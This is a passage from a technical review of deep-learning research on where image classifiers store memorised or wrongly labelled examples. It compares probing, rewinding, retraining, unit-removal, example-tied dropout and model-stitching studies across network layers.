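Exchanging the tunnels barely changed accuracy, but exchanging the extractors greatly reduced it. Apparently the late layers compressed any input into five groups, and the earlier layers held the information about particular classes. A tunnel can therefore impair transfer even if it contains no information about the original classes. Probes on the second-task network are consistent with this. A new classifier for the first task reached 74.4% on the extractor's output, but only 56.1% when that output had also passed through the first-task tunnel.

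The experiment is limited as a general test of late layers because both tasks came from the same dataset and had the same number of classes, and the second tunnel developed from the first. A tunnel trained on a task with fewer classes did poorly on a task with more.

It is also unclear how common tunnels are. *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?* (2024), which used 64 trained networks and 8,604 probes, found no tunnel in widely used ImageNet networks except ResNet-50. Low image resolution and few classes made the effect stronger, and the CIFAR-10 experiments have both. The exception matters for Kornblith's results because ResNet-50 was the main network in that study, although the main findings also held for Inception v3. Tunnels are best seen as something that happens when a network has many more layers than its task needs, not as a fixed feature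 of late layers.

### The best layer in current models

During pretraining, large models learn from huge collections of text or images before anyone chooses a particular use for them. Many users then freeze the model and fit a probe to its last layer. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested whether the last layer is the best choice for language models. They used each layer's activations as representations of texts and scored them on 32 tasks, including classification and clustering. In nearly every task, an earlier layer scored higher than the last one. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16% depending on the model, and the best layer was often near the middle.

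Their explanation is that the last layer of a language model becomes too specialised for its pretraining task. Most of these models are autoregressive, meaning they learn to predict the next word or word fragment from those before it. The last layer has to prepare that prediction, and a representation suited to this may not help with recognising the topic of the whole text. Among image models, Skean and colleagues found that accuracy peaked in the middle layers only for AIM, which predicts the next patch of an image. In four models with other training tasks, accuracy rose all the way to the last layer, so Skean and colleagues concluded that autoregressive training was the main cause.

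Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026), in *Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, objected that this comparison had tested the image models only on ImageNet, which was part of their pretraining data. They fitted probes to a non-autoregressive vision transformer for 11 other datasets. The late layers did well on flower photographs, which the model handled well, but on CIFAR-10 images with added speckle noise, the last layers were clearly worse than earlier ones. After they fine-tuned the whole network on a dataset, the last layer became the best for that dataset. Late layers thus seem to be best for whatever the network has most recently trained on, whether or not the network is autoregressive.

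Odonnat and colleagues did not directly measure how far each dataset was from the pretraining data. They ranked the datasets by accuracy after fine-tuning, which also depends on how hard the images are to recognise. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026), a larger study by some of the same researchers, provides better evidence. It covers more than 144,000 probe evaluations on 15 vision models and nine language models. In one test, the researchers fitted probes to ordinary CIFAR-10 images and applied them to versions with blur, snow, noise or reduced contrast at three levels of severity. As the corruption became more severe, the layer where probes performed best was earlier in the network.

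Across 18 image datasets, choosing the best place in the network instead of the standard one helped more on difficult datasets, with a rank correlation of 0.87. Difficulty was measured as the average error of a probe on the last layer's output. Part of this correlation is expected, because a probe that already scores 99% has almost no room to improve, but that objection doesn't apply to the shift in the best layer under corruption. The advantage was smaller for models pretrained on more data. Among models of the same size, it averaged 4.4 percentage points for the original vision transformer and 1.7 for DINOv3. A larger pretraining set is more likely to contain similar images, though the models also differ in other ways.

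In vision models, the best place for a probe was still most often in the final layer, so these results do not mean that middle layers are generally better in vision. Each transformer layer carries out several operations, and Odonnat and colleagues fitted probes after each one. In vision models, activations inside the final layer were frequently more useful than its output.

In language models the best depth was more consistent, between 50% and 70% of the way through. But moving the probe from the last block's output to the output of the block at 60% depth changed average accuracy by only −1.1 to +1.3 points across the nine models. Taking the activations from an intermediate step inside that block gained 2.4 points on average. Some of what earlier studies attributed to late layers may be due to measuring only at the end of each block.

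Useful information can also be spread over several layers. In *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations*, Batra, Gumber and colleagues (2026) select layers one at a time, each for what it adds to those already chosen, and fit the classifier to the combination. Across a wide range of models, this did better than using the last layer alone, and the advantage grew with depth. A single most transferable layer may therefore not exist.

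### Specific to classes or to records

Kornblith and colleagues conclude that late-layer representations overfit to the classes a network was trained on, not to the individual photographs. They fitted new classifiers for ImageNet's own 1,000 classes, using 40,000 photographs that the networks had not trained on. The networks with the greatest class separation did best, although they had done worst on other collections. If their late layers had only been tuned to the training photographs, this advantage should not have carried over to new ones. The results on Oxford-IIIT Pets support the conclusion, since 25 of its 37 breeds are also ImageNet classes and it was the only collection on which slightly more class separation than usual helped.

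A network's late layers can learn features that suit its classes and still memorise some training photographs. Transfer experiments cannot show how much the network has memorised, because they measure average accuracy on a new task, not the effect of any one training photograph.

Layers can transfer perfectly and still contain memorised examples. Suppose that a unit in layer 2 of baseA responds only to the blotch on one mislabelled truck. Copying layers 1 and 2 into a network for B would also copy that unit, but accuracy on B would hardly change, because almost no photograph in B has such a blotch. The new network would then contain a trace of a photograph from A, although it was never trained as a whole on A, and its accuracy would not reveal the trace. Experiments with random labels test memorisation more directly.

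## Training on wrong labels and reading each layer

Researchers use wrong labels to track memorisation across a network's layers. They corrupt some of the labels, train the network until it gives nearly every image its assigned label, then examine its representations at each layer. If an image of a truck labelled "frog" is represented among other trucks in layer 3 but among frogs in layer 5, its wrong label has become readable between those layers.

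In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, networks fitted CIFAR-10 perfectly at every level of label corruption. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) measures this memorisation as the dependence between a network's predictions and the assigned labels among images of the same true class. For photographs of trucks, the question is whether knowing which ones are labelled "frog" helps to predict the network's answers. The same question can be asked about a single layer's representations.

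### Sorting the same images in two ways

In *On the Geometry of Generalization and Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021) shuffled the labels of half the training images in CIFAR-100. They trained VGG-16 on this data until it got more than 99% of the training labels right, or for 1,000 epochs, and then measured how each layer grouped four sets of images.

| Set | Images | Label in training | Label in the analysis |
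|---|---|---|---|
| Unpermuted | Training images with untouched labels | True | True |
| Permuted | Training images with shuffled labels | Random | Random |
| Restored | The same images as in the permuted set | Random | True |
| Test | Images outside the training set | None | True |

The permuted and restored sets differ only in how the researchers sort the images. A layer that groups images by what they show keeps the restored classes apart and mixes up the permuted ones, while a layer that groups them by assigned label does the opposite.

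Stephenson and colleagues left in the permuted set the images that had kept their true label by chance, about one in a hundred. If they had removed these images, the label "frog" would have guaranteed that a photograph did not show a frog, and the network could have learned from that without memorising anything.

In any layer, the representations of all images with the same label form a cloud of points. To measure how well a layer separates the clouds, the researchers assigned each of the 100 clouds at random to one of two sides and asked whether a flat boundary could divide the sides without cutting through a cloud. This is easy in a space with many dimensions and hard in one with few. The capacity of a layer is

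capacity = number of clouds ÷ number of dimensions at which half of the random assignments succeed

If 100 clouds need 500 dimensions, the capacity is 0.2. With 50 images per cloud, as in this study, the theoretical minimum is 0.04, or 2,500 dimensions for 100 clouds. A capacity near this minimum means the images in a cloud have almost nothing useful in common. Two other measures describe each cloud. Its radius is the typical distance from its centre to the points that determine the boundary, and its dimension is roughly the number of directions in which those points spread. Small clouds that spread in few directions are easier to separate.

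Accuracy on new images peaked early, then fell as the network fitted the random labels. At the peak, the network gave many mislabelled images their true class, even though training pushed it towards the wrong labels. At this point, capacity rose with depth for the unpermuted, restored and test sets, while for the permuted set it stayed near the minimum in every layer.

By the end of training, the early layers had hardly changed in these measures. They still grouped mislabelled images by true class, though only loosely, since early layers do not separate any classes well. The measures changed abruptly from the twelfth of the 13 convolutional layers onward. The capacity of the permuted set rose and its clouds shrank, while the capacity of the restored set fell below its earlier level. The last layers separated images that the preceding layers had brought together and regrouped them by assigned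 label.

ResNet-18 regrouped the images in its last two layers. AlexNet, an older network with fewer layers, regrouped them more weakly in its last three. The regrouping can also start earlier. Stephenson and colleagues also trained a network of five fully connected layers on artificial data, and there the permuted set began to separate after the second layer.

### Rewinding one layer at a time

Capacity describes activations, but the labels are stored in weights. Stephenson and colleagues therefore took the fully trained VGG-16 and rewound one layer at a time, restoring its weights from an earlier epoch and leaving all the other layers unchanged.

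Rewinding the last convolutional layer restored most of the lost accuracy on new images, even though the three linear layers after it kept their final weights. The network became more than 90% as accurate as the early-stopping version, saved at the epoch when that accuracy peaked. Together, the linear layers have about 19 million weights, eight times as many as the rewound layer, so they had plenty of room to memorise labels. Either they had not done so, or what they had memorised only worked with the exact output of the layer before them.

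The other networks gave similar results. Rewinding the last layer of AlexNet recovered a significant part of the lost accuracy, and rewinding had the same effect in the last two layers of ResNet-18. For the last layer tested in ResNet-18, accuracy on new images was highest when the layer was rewound all the way to its random starting weights.

Rewinding an early layer did not help, and the further back the researchers rewound it, the worse the network performed. The early layers' weights also took longer to settle than those of the late layers, although the early layers' representations settled first. The early layers were therefore still changing in ways the rest of the network depended on while it was memorising the labels. Rewinding cannot show whether these changes were part of the memorisation or the ordinary co-adaptation that Yosinski and colleagues found between neighbouring layers.

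### Nearest neighbours in each layer

Cohen, Giryes and Sapiro (2018), in *DNN or k-NN*, had already found a similar pattern with simpler tools. They trained a Wide-ResNet, a 28-layer network with many feature maps per layer, on either true labels or completely random ones. They then fitted three probes to its layers. One was a nearest-neighbour probe that finds the 30 training images with the most similar representations and takes their most common label. The other two were linear probes, an SVM and logistic regression.

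With true labels, the probes' accuracy on new images rose gradually through the network, but with random labels, they could recover the assigned labels of the training images only in the last layers. The pattern held for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

Cohen and colleagues also measured how often the nearest-neighbour probe on the last representation before the readout gave the same answer as the network. For networks trained on true labels, agreement on new images approached 100% as depth increased. The readout of such a network therefore works much like a search for similar training images, a form of memorisation that helps with new images.

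With random labels, this agreement broke down once the network had fitted every training label. Cohen and colleagues compared the probabilities that the probe and the network gave to each class. Before that point, the difference between the two changed in the same way on training images and new ones. Afterwards, it shrank towards zero on the training images and grew on the new ones. The network had grouped the training images by their random labels, and these groups did not indicate where a new image belonged.

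### Prediction depth

Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, used nearest-neighbour probes to measure each image's prediction depth. They fitted 30-neighbour probes to the input, the hidden layers and the softmax output. An image's prediction depth is the earliest point at which the probe and all later probes agree with the network's final answer.

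Here is how it works for three invented images in the six-layer network, with the answer of each probe:

| Probe at | Ship seen from the side, "ship" | Cat seen from behind, "cat" | Truck with the wrong label, "frog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input (0) | ship | frog | ship |
| Layer 1 | ship | frog | truck |
| Layer 2 | ship | cat | truck |
| Layer 3 | ship | frog | truck |
| Layer 4 | ship | cat | truck |
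| Layer 5 | ship | cat | frog |
| Layer 6 (softmax) | ship | cat | frog |
| **Prediction depth** | **0** | **4** | **5** |

The cat has a depth of 4 rather than 2 because the probe at layer 3 predicted "frog" again. The truck's depth is based on agreement with the network's answer, even though that answer is wrong.

The probes can predict "truck" even though they use the corrupted labels, because most truck photographs are still labelled "truck". Suppose that 40% of the labels are random draws from the ten classes. A random draw is right one time in ten, so about 64% of truck photographs still have the label "truck" and only 4% have the label "frog". If all 30 neighbours of the mislabelled truck show trucks, about 19 are labelled "truck" and one is labelled "frog", so the probe predicts "truck". It can predict "frog" only after the network has moved the photograph away from the other trucks.

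Baldock and colleagues ran this test on VGG-16, trained on CIFAR-10 with 40% random labels. Probes in the early layers put the mislabelled images in their true classes, while those in the later layers gave the assigned labels. During training, the network had also learned the true classes before the random labels. More generally, images that a network learned early in training tended to have a small prediction depth. Across 250 networks per dataset, predictions with a small depth were also more consistent between training runs.

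The depth at which an image's class becomes readable can be large even when the labels are correct. Baldock and colleagues trained VGG-16 to tell horses from deer using correct labels, a loss that stops rewarding the network once an answer is right, and very small training steps. The training images separated into their classes only in the very last layers. The network's accuracy was 69.5%, compared with 87.6% for one trained in the usual way, so it may have memorised more of the correct labels. Either way, the depth depends on the training method as well as on the image.

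### Rare images are not like wrong labels

Prediction depth also offers a check on whether results for wrong labels extend to unusual images with correct ones. Baldock and colleagues computed it twice for each image, once from networks that had trained on the image and once from networks that had not. The two depths can differ, which gives four extremes. The examples are CIFAR-10 birds in ResNet-18:

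| | Small depth when trained on | Large depth when trained on |
|---|---|---|
| **Small depth when left out** | Easy: small garden birds | Looks like another class: birds in flight against a blue sky, which resemble aeroplanes |
| **Large depth when left out** | Ambiguous unless the label is given: ostriches | Ambiguous either way: unclear photographs and rare kinds of bird |

Mislabelled images behave like the birds that look like aeroplanes. A network that has not trained on them quickly and confidently predicts something other than the assigned label, while a network that has trained on them needs most of its layers to reach that label. Rare birds can also have a large depth in training, but for them the early layers produce no strong prediction that later layers must override.

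The ostriches are harder to fit into the usual account. A network often misclassifies such images when they are left out of training and classifies them correctly when they are included, so their memorisation value is high. Yet their labels can be read from the early layers. Baldock and colleagues picked the 100 clearest cases of this kind from all classes of CIFAR-10 and tested networks that had not trained on them. The networks' final predictions were right for 25% of the images, but a nearest-neighbour probe at layer 4 was right for 98%.

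The early layers had thus placed these images correctly without ever having trained on them, and the later layers had led them astray. Training on such an image may mostly stop the later layers from doing this. If so, the label is readable early while the change that memorises it takes effect late. (The probe is no practical remedy, because the researchers needed the true labels to find these 100 images.)

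### Networks trained only on random labels

*What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2020) found that the early layers learn something useful even when every label is random.

Their explanation starts with small patches of the images. A patch of 3 by 3 pixels with three colours contains 27 numbers. Some patterns in these numbers, such as overall brightness, vary much more than others, such as fine detail. Let *σᵢ* be the standard deviation of the patches along pattern *i*, and let *τᵢ* be the same quantity for the filters in layer 1. Maennel and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, training on random labels gives the filters the same main patterns of variation as the patches.

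The proof relies on symmetry. Suppose that the patches follow a normal distribution centred on zero and that the random starting weights favour no direction. Reversing the sign of pattern *i* in every patch then changes nothing about the distribution of the data. The labels are random, so they don't reveal the reversal either. Write *wᵢ* for the amount of pattern *i* in a trained filter. Since *wᵢ* and −*wᵢ* are equally likely whatever the amount of another pattern *j*,

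average of *wᵢwⱼ* = average of (−*wᵢ*)*wⱼ* = −(average of *wᵢwⱼ*)

and the average must be zero. The patterns therefore vary independently of each other in the filters, just as they do in the patches, in the sense that they are uncorrelated. All that remains for training to determine is how strongly each pattern appears, which is a function *τᵢ* = *f*(*σᵢ*). In the experiments this function first rose and then fell, much like the response in Chowers and Weiss's formula.

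Real photographs are not normally distributed, but the filters of a small network trained on CIFAR-10 stayed closely aligned with the patches throughout training. This happened with both random and true labels, presumably because a patch of nine pixels contains almost no information about what the whole image shows.

To test whether the alignment is useful, Maennel and colleagues took a small network with three convolutional layers and set the filters in the first, the first two or all three from the statistics of the images, without using labels. They then trained the network on true labels.

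| Layers set from image statistics | Accuracy on new images after 100 training steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 53% |
| 1 | 33% | 55% |
| 1 and 2 | 37% | 56% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 40% | 56% |

With all three layers set this way, the network did as well as one whose first three layers came from a network trained on random labels. The benefit of the transferred layers thus seems to come from averages over many images, not from what the network had memorised about particular images.

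### When late layers get in the way

Training on random labels can also make a network slower to learn its next task. Maennel and colleagues trained VGG-16 on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels, then replaced the readout and trained the whole network on 25,000 other images. Before the second round of training, they scaled each layer's weights back to their original size, because training on random labels tends to enlarge the weights, which can itself speed up later training.

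The network learned the second set of images faster than a new network did with five random classes, but more slowly with 50 random classes and somewhat larger starting weights. The two settings also differed slightly in training length and learning rate. In both settings, when the second task used true labels, the network's final accuracy on new images was lower than a new network's.

The researchers traced the slowdown to inactive units, mostly in the late layers. If a rectified unit's weighted sum is negative for every image, its output and gradient are always zero, so training can no longer change its weights. In the slower network, many late units became inactive as soon as the second task began and stayed that way. In a smaller network, widening the layer before the readout from 64 units to 1,024 reduced the problem.

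This harm differs from the one that neural collapse suggests. Silent units pass on nothing, so the late layers did not interfere with the new task by passing on information about the old labels. Late layers are not always harmful, though. In three other sets of experiments, with a small convolutional network, VGG-16 and ResNet-18, copying more layers from the network trained on random labels made the second task faster to learn.

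### Augmentation and benign memorisation

Most experiments with random labels leave out data augmentation, the standard practice of training on altered copies of each image. In *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization*, Anagnostidis, Bachmann and colleagues (2022) trained a network on completely random labels, with and without random crops, flips, colour changes and blends of two images. The network consisted of an encoder, usually ResNet-18 without its readout, and a projector, a small network with one hidden layer that turns the encoder's output into class scores.

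To see what the encoder had learned, they fitted a nearest-neighbour probe to its output, using the true labels of the training images, and tested it on new images:

| How ResNet-18 was trained | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all (random weights) | 40.6% | 16.6% | 4.6% |
| Random labels | 12.4% | 5.0% | 2.4% |
| Random labels with augmentation | 76.2% | 42.7% | 33.4% |
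| True labels | 83.6% | 50.5% | 38.3% |
| True labels with augmentation | 91.3% | 68.2% | 46.6% |

Training on random labels without augmentation left the encoder's output much worse than that of an untrained network. With augmentation, the network still fitted every random label, but the encoder's output was nearly as good as that of a network trained on true labels without augmentation. Anagnostidis and colleagues call this benign memorisation.

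They also fitted probes to each layer, once with the true labels and once with the random ones. Throughout the encoder, probes for the random labels did no better than guessing. In the projector, they did very well, while probes for the true classes fell to chance. Memorisation was thus visible only in the last layers. The boundary had been less sharp in the experiments without augmentation, where probes for the true classes lost accuracy well inside the encoder. Their accuracy had fallen only from 36.9% to 34.3% after the first of ResNet-18's four stages, but from 36.2% to 14.9% after the fourth.

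The 36.9% is also a reason for caution about early layers, because it comes from a network with random weights. Photographs of ships resemble each other, if only because most contain a lot of blue, and early layers preserve such similarities even before training. An early layer that still groups mislabelled images by true class may therefore have changed little from its starting point.

Anagnostidis and colleagues explain benign memorisation by the network's limited capacity, meaning the number of arbitrary labels it can fit in a given number of training steps. The network has enough capacity for fifty thousand images, but not for an endless supply of altered copies. To fit the labels, it has to treat all copies of a photograph alike. Features that ignore cropping and colour changes are also good for recognising objects.

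Their measurements support this account. They divided the average distance between two altered copies of the same photograph by the average distance between different photographs, so a ratio of zero would mean the alterations made no difference. The ratio was 0.87 in the untrained network and 0.99 after training on random labels without augmentation. With augmentation, it was 0.68 for random labels and 0.69 for true labels.

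Altered copies help the network find a shortcut because they come from the same photograph, not because they add examples of the same true class. In a further experiment, the researchers took 1,000 photographs with random labels and, instead of altering them, paired each one with 50 other photographs of the same true class, giving these the same random label. Probe accuracy was only 12.4%, compared with 54.7% for ordinary augmentation of 1,000 photographs.

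For about 3,000 epochs, neither the training loss nor the probes improved, and then both began to improve rapidly. The network could fit the labels within the available training time only if the projector was large enough.

### Where a label is readable and where it is stored

In all these experiments with deep image networks, the wrong labels become readable only in the late layers. This doesn't show that the late layers store them, because probes measure activations, and the activations of layer 5, for example, depend on the weights of layers 1 to 5.

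In the earlier example, a unit in layer 2 responds to the blotch on the mislabelled truck. The photograph's nearest neighbours in that layer are other trucks, at a distance of about 10. If the unit adds a difference of 1, the distance becomes √(10² + 1²), or about 10.05, so the neighbours stay the same and the probe still classifies the photograph as a truck. Layers 3 to 5 then amplify the difference until the photograph lies among frogs. Its prediction depth is 5, although resetting that one unit in layer 2 would erase the memorised label. Capacity would not reveal the unit either, because it describes whole clouds of images.

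The encoder in the experiments on benign memorisation may have a similar role. Each photograph is given its random label individually, so the projector can produce that label only if the encoder's output still distinguishes the photograph from thousands of others. Nearest-neighbour probes for the random labels would not detect this distinguishing information.

A probe can also recover labels that the network never memorised. In *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025) developed a probe that finds, for each label, the main directions in which the representations of its training images vary. It then gives an image the label whose directions are closest in angle to the image's representation. When they used corrupted labels to fit this probe to networks trained on true labels, it reproduced many of the corrupted labels in some cases. The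 memorisation was in the probe, since the networks had never trained on those labels.

In their main experiment, they instead trained networks on corrupted labels and fitted the probe with the same labels. With one exception, the probe on at least one layer was better than the network itself at recognising the true classes of new images. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the probe's accuracy was up to 119% higher, more than double the network's. The networks' own accuracy was low because the researchers had left out the usual measures against overfitting, but the networks clearly still contained the information needed for better answers.

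Some of it was even in the last representation before the readout. In a follow-up, *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026) built a linear probe for that layer from the corrupted training data and replaced the readout's weights with it. In many cases this made the network more accurate on new images without further training. So wrong labels can do part of their damage in the readout, even when the representation before it is still fairly good. The follow-up also confirms the need for caution about early layers. With heavily corrupted labels, probes on the first layers of an untrained ResNet-18 did better than the network itself did at any point in training.

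Stephenson and colleagues' rewinding experiment comes closest of all this evidence to testing where the network stores the wrong labels, because it changes weights. But in VGG-16, everything that reaches the output passes through the last convolutional layer, so rewinding that layer could remove either the stored labels or the amplification that lets an unusual activation from layer 2 affect the output. Accuracy on new images would recover in both cases. Distinguishing between them requires changing layers throughout the network and checking the answers for the mislabelled images themselves. Maini, Mozer and colleagues did this and found that memorisation is not confined to the last layers.

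## Changing single layers to find where memorised examples are stored

Probes show where a wrong label becomes readable, but they don't show which weights store it. A better test of storage is to change the weights of one layer and leave the others alone. If layer 5 loses everything it learned from the mislabelled truck and the network still outputs "frog", the other layers must hold enough information to produce the wrong label.

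If the answer changes to "truck" instead, layer 5 may have stored the label, but amplification or broken co-adaptation could also explain the change.

Maini and colleagues applied this kind of test across the whole depth of a network. They trained ResNet-9, ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer for 50 epochs on CIFAR-10, MNIST and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). In most experiments, 10% of the training images had wrong labels.

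### Gradients, rewinding and retraining

Training changes weights only through gradients, so Maini and colleagues first compared the gradients from correctly labelled and mislabelled images in each layer. If memorisation happened mainly in the late layers, the mislabelled images should have had unusually large gradients there, but no layer stood out. Throughout the network, the 10% of images with wrong labels contributed about as much to the gradient as the other 90% together. The two groups' gradients also pointed in largely opposite directions. Between epochs 10 and 30, the cosine of the angle between them was mostly below −0.75 in every layer, where −1 means exactly opposite.

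This is weak evidence about where the labels are stored. A layer's total gradient is the sum of the two parts and approaches zero as training converges. By then the parts must be nearly equal and opposite in every layer, whichever layers store the labels. Stephenson and colleagues, who concluded that memorisation happens mostly in the last layers, also found that the two groups of images had gradients of similar size late in training.

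In a more informative experiment, Maini and colleagues rewound one layer at a time to its weights from earlier in training, then counted how many mislabelled images still received their assigned labels. Before epoch 30, the networks had learned fewer than 20% of these labels. Yet when the researchers rewound one of the final layers to a point before epoch 30, the otherwise fully trained network still gave most of the wrong labels.

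Which layers mattered most depended on the network and the dataset. In ResNet-50, whose convolutional layers form four main groups, the third group mattered most for CIFAR-10 and the final group for MNIST. Late layers can therefore be important for memorisation, but are not always. The layers that mattered for mislabelled images also mattered for correctly labelled ones, so rewinding could not separate the storage of wrong labels from ordinary processing.

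Maini and colleagues reset one layer to its random starting weights, froze all the others and trained the reset layer for up to 20 epochs on correctly labelled images only. For most layers of ResNet-9, including the last few, the network still gave nearly all the mislabelled images their wrong labels again at some point during this retraining.

The result is easiest to understand for the readout. If the earlier layers already represent the truck photograph much as they represent frogs, a new readout that learns to recognise real frogs will also classify the truck as a frog. An early layer can be redundant for a different reason. A new layer 1 may learn to supply the edges and colours that the later layers need, while their unchanged weights still cause the truck to be classified as a frog.

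If the network predicts the wrong labels again after a layer is retrained, that layer was redundant, because the other layers contain enough information to produce them. If it doesn't, the layer may still have been redundant. Many different weights can fit the correctly labelled images, and retraining may settle on some that do not preserve the wrong labels. Layer 5 of the network trained on MNIST shows how this can happen. During retraining, accuracy on the wrong labels rose above 70%, far above chance, but it ended below 10%. *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?* (2024), which applies the same test to text classifiers, also warns against treating a failure to recover the wrong labels as proof that the layer stored them.

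On their project page, Maini and colleagues describe layers 4 and 5 of ResNet-9, near the middle of the network, as more important for memorisation because all the other layers could be retrained to 100% accuracy on the wrong labels. However, the experiment only failed to show that these two layers are redundant.

A layer may store a memorised label even if resetting that layer alone has no effect. If layers 3 and 6 each contain enough information to produce the label "frog", resetting either one changes nothing, but resetting both might erase the label. The experiment therefore shows that the last layer is not the only store, but it does not show that the late layers as a group store nothing.

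### Rare images with correct labels

Maini and colleagues repeated the tests without wrong labels, using a published score that estimates how reliably a network classifies an image it has not trained on. They counted images with a score below 0.5 as atypical. As before, rewinding suggested that several layers were involved. In the retraining test, they could reset any single layer, train it only on typical images and still reach 100% accuracy on the atypical ones at some point during retraining.

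They conclude that memorisation of atypical images is even more dispersed than memorisation of wrong labels. It may also contribute to the result that a layer trained on ordinary cats learns something that helps with the cat seen from behind, whereas a layer trained on ordinary trucks learns nothing that helps to call a truck a frog. This makes the test easier to pass for atypical images than for wrong labels, but it is unlikely to explain the full 100%, since networks classify the atypical images correctly less than half the time without training on them.

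### How many units one label needs

Maini and colleagues then looked for the individual units that a prediction depends on. A unit is a whole feature map in convolutional layers and a single weight in linear layers. For a chosen image, they searched ResNet-9 for the unit whose removal would most increase the loss on that image without raising the average loss on other training images. They set its output to zero and repeated the search until the network's prediction changed. They averaged the output over five copies of the image with added noise, to avoid relying on quirks in the network's response to one exact image.

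The search covered 1,000 correctly labelled and 1,000 mislabelled CIFAR-10 images. It took an average of 15.7 unit removals to change the model's answer for a correctly labelled image and 5.1 for a mislabelled one. More than 90% of the mislabelled images needed fewer than ten. Accuracy on the rest of the training set was on average 10% higher after the removals for a mislabelled image than after those for a correctly labelled one.

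The units were scattered over several layers, in much the same pattern for both groups of images. Maini and colleagues therefore claim that a small number of units, spread through the network, memorise each example.

The number of removals may also reflect how fragile an answer is. The mislabelled truck still has wheels and a cab, so most of what the network has learned favours "truck". A small disturbance might be enough to change the output to "truck", even if hundreds of units store the wrong answer. The experiment shows that the wrong answer depends on those roughly five units, but they need not contain all the information that produces it.

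### Deciding in advance where memorisation goes

Maini and colleagues demonstrate this more directly with a training method they call example-tied dropout. Ordinary dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training, so the network cannot rely too heavily on any of them. Example-tied dropout keeps some units in each layer always on and assigns each training image a small, fixed set of the remaining units, which are on only when the network trains on that image. After training, the researchers switch off all these image-specific units.

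The always-on units train on every image, so they are well suited to learning features that many images share. The image-specific units can learn what distinguishes a particular image. The table shows ResNet-9's accuracy before and after the researchers switched off the image-specific units. For mislabelled images, accuracy means how often the network's prediction matches the wrong label.

| Dataset | Correctly labelled training images | Mislabelled training images | New images |
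|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.9% → 90.8% | 99.3% → 3.1% | 79.3% → 82.7% |
| MNIST | 100% → 99.2% | 100% → 0.1% | 99.0% → 99.3% |
| SVHN | 99.9% → 95.8% | 99.6% → 1.4% | 89.5% → 89.6% |

The network almost stopped predicting the wrong labels, while its accuracy on new images rose slightly. Its 3.1% accuracy on the wrong labels is below the 10% expected from random guessing among ten classes, presumably because it now classifies most of the mislabelled photographs by what they really show. Among the images with their original labels, most of those whose labels it no longer predicted were ambiguous, unusual or already mislabelled in the original dataset.

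A shortage of units does not explain the result, because a network with ordinary dropout and a network with only 40% of its weights both fitted more than 99% of the wrong labels. The method also worked over a wide range of settings. When each image had 10% of the units to itself, raising the share of always-on units from 10% to 60% increased the final accuracy on the wrong labels only from 2.9% to 4.9%.

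Where a network stores memorised labels therefore depends on the training method as well as on the network's depth. Example-tied dropout creates a separation that ordinary training does not encourage, so its success doesn't show that an ordinary network keeps memorised labels apart from general features. The method also used image-specific units throughout the network, so it directed memorisation to particular units rather than particular layers.

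### Why two rewinding experiments disagree

In Stephenson and colleagues' experiment, rewinding the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 recovered most of the accuracy that memorisation had cost. In Maini and colleagues' experiment, rewinding the final layers left most memorised labels in place. The studies differed in nearly every respect:

| | Stephenson and colleagues | Maini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
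| Networks | VGG-16, AlexNet, ResNet-18 | ResNet-9, ResNet-50, small vision transformer |
| Images | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, MNIST, SVHN |
| Share of labels changed | 50% | Usually 10%, also 5% and 20% |
| Length of training | 1,000 epochs | 50 epochs |
| Main measure after rewinding | Accuracy on new images | Accuracy on the wrong labels of training images |

The last row matters most because it means the results do not strictly contradict each other. Suppose a network has memorised a photograph of a truck mislabelled "frog", and this makes it misclassify new trucks that look similar. Rewinding a late layer might weaken this effect enough for the network to classify the new trucks correctly while still classifying the memorised photograph as a frog. Accuracy on new images would then recover, as Stephenson and colleagues found, even though the network kept the wrong label, as Maini and colleagues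 found.

The two studies also rewound different "last" layers. Stephenson and colleagues left VGG-16's final linear layers unchanged, and accuracy still recovered, which agrees with Maini and colleagues' finding that the readout is redundant. The studies do disagree about the late convolutional layers, although Maini and colleagues found that the last group in ResNet-50 mattered most on MNIST.

The amount of memorisation may explain some of the remaining difference. Changing half the labels in CIFAR-100 gives a network about 25,000 arbitrary labels to learn, five times as many as changing 10% in CIFAR-10. A network may fit 5,000 exceptions with small changes in many layers but need to reorganise its late representations to fit 25,000. Long training could have a similar effect, since neural collapse draws images with the same assigned label together in the late layers. Neither study isolated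 these conditions well enough to show which of them matters.

### Joining a clean network to a noisy one

Researchers can also replace a whole run of layers at once, using model stitching. They join the early layers of one trained network to the late layers of another, freeze both parts and train a small connecting layer between them. This layer converts the first network's activations into a form the second can use, which reduces the problem of co-adaptation. It is usually a convolution applied to one position at a time, so it can recombine feature maps but cannot do much processing of its own.

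*Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) reports that two networks with the same design, trained on CIFAR-10 from different random weights, can be stitched together at any layer with almost no loss of accuracy. The same was roughly true of networks trained on separate sets of images. A large change after stitching is therefore probably due to something other than the random starting weights.

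Gupta, Saha and Rai (2026), in *Probing Layer-Wise Memorization and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks via Model Stitching*, compared a clean network, trained on correct labels, with a noisy one, trained on partly wrong labels. They used a small convolutional network and three sizes of ResNet on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with varying amounts of label noise.

Cleaning the early layers of the noisy network sharply reduced memorisation and improved accuracy on new images. It also made the later layers behave more like those of the clean network. When the cleaning extended far enough, the network did about as well on new images as one trained without wrong labels. A network with noisy early layers and clean late ones could not memorise perfectly. Gupta and colleagues take this as evidence that late layers have the dominant role in memorisation, although early layers are just as important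 for generalisation.

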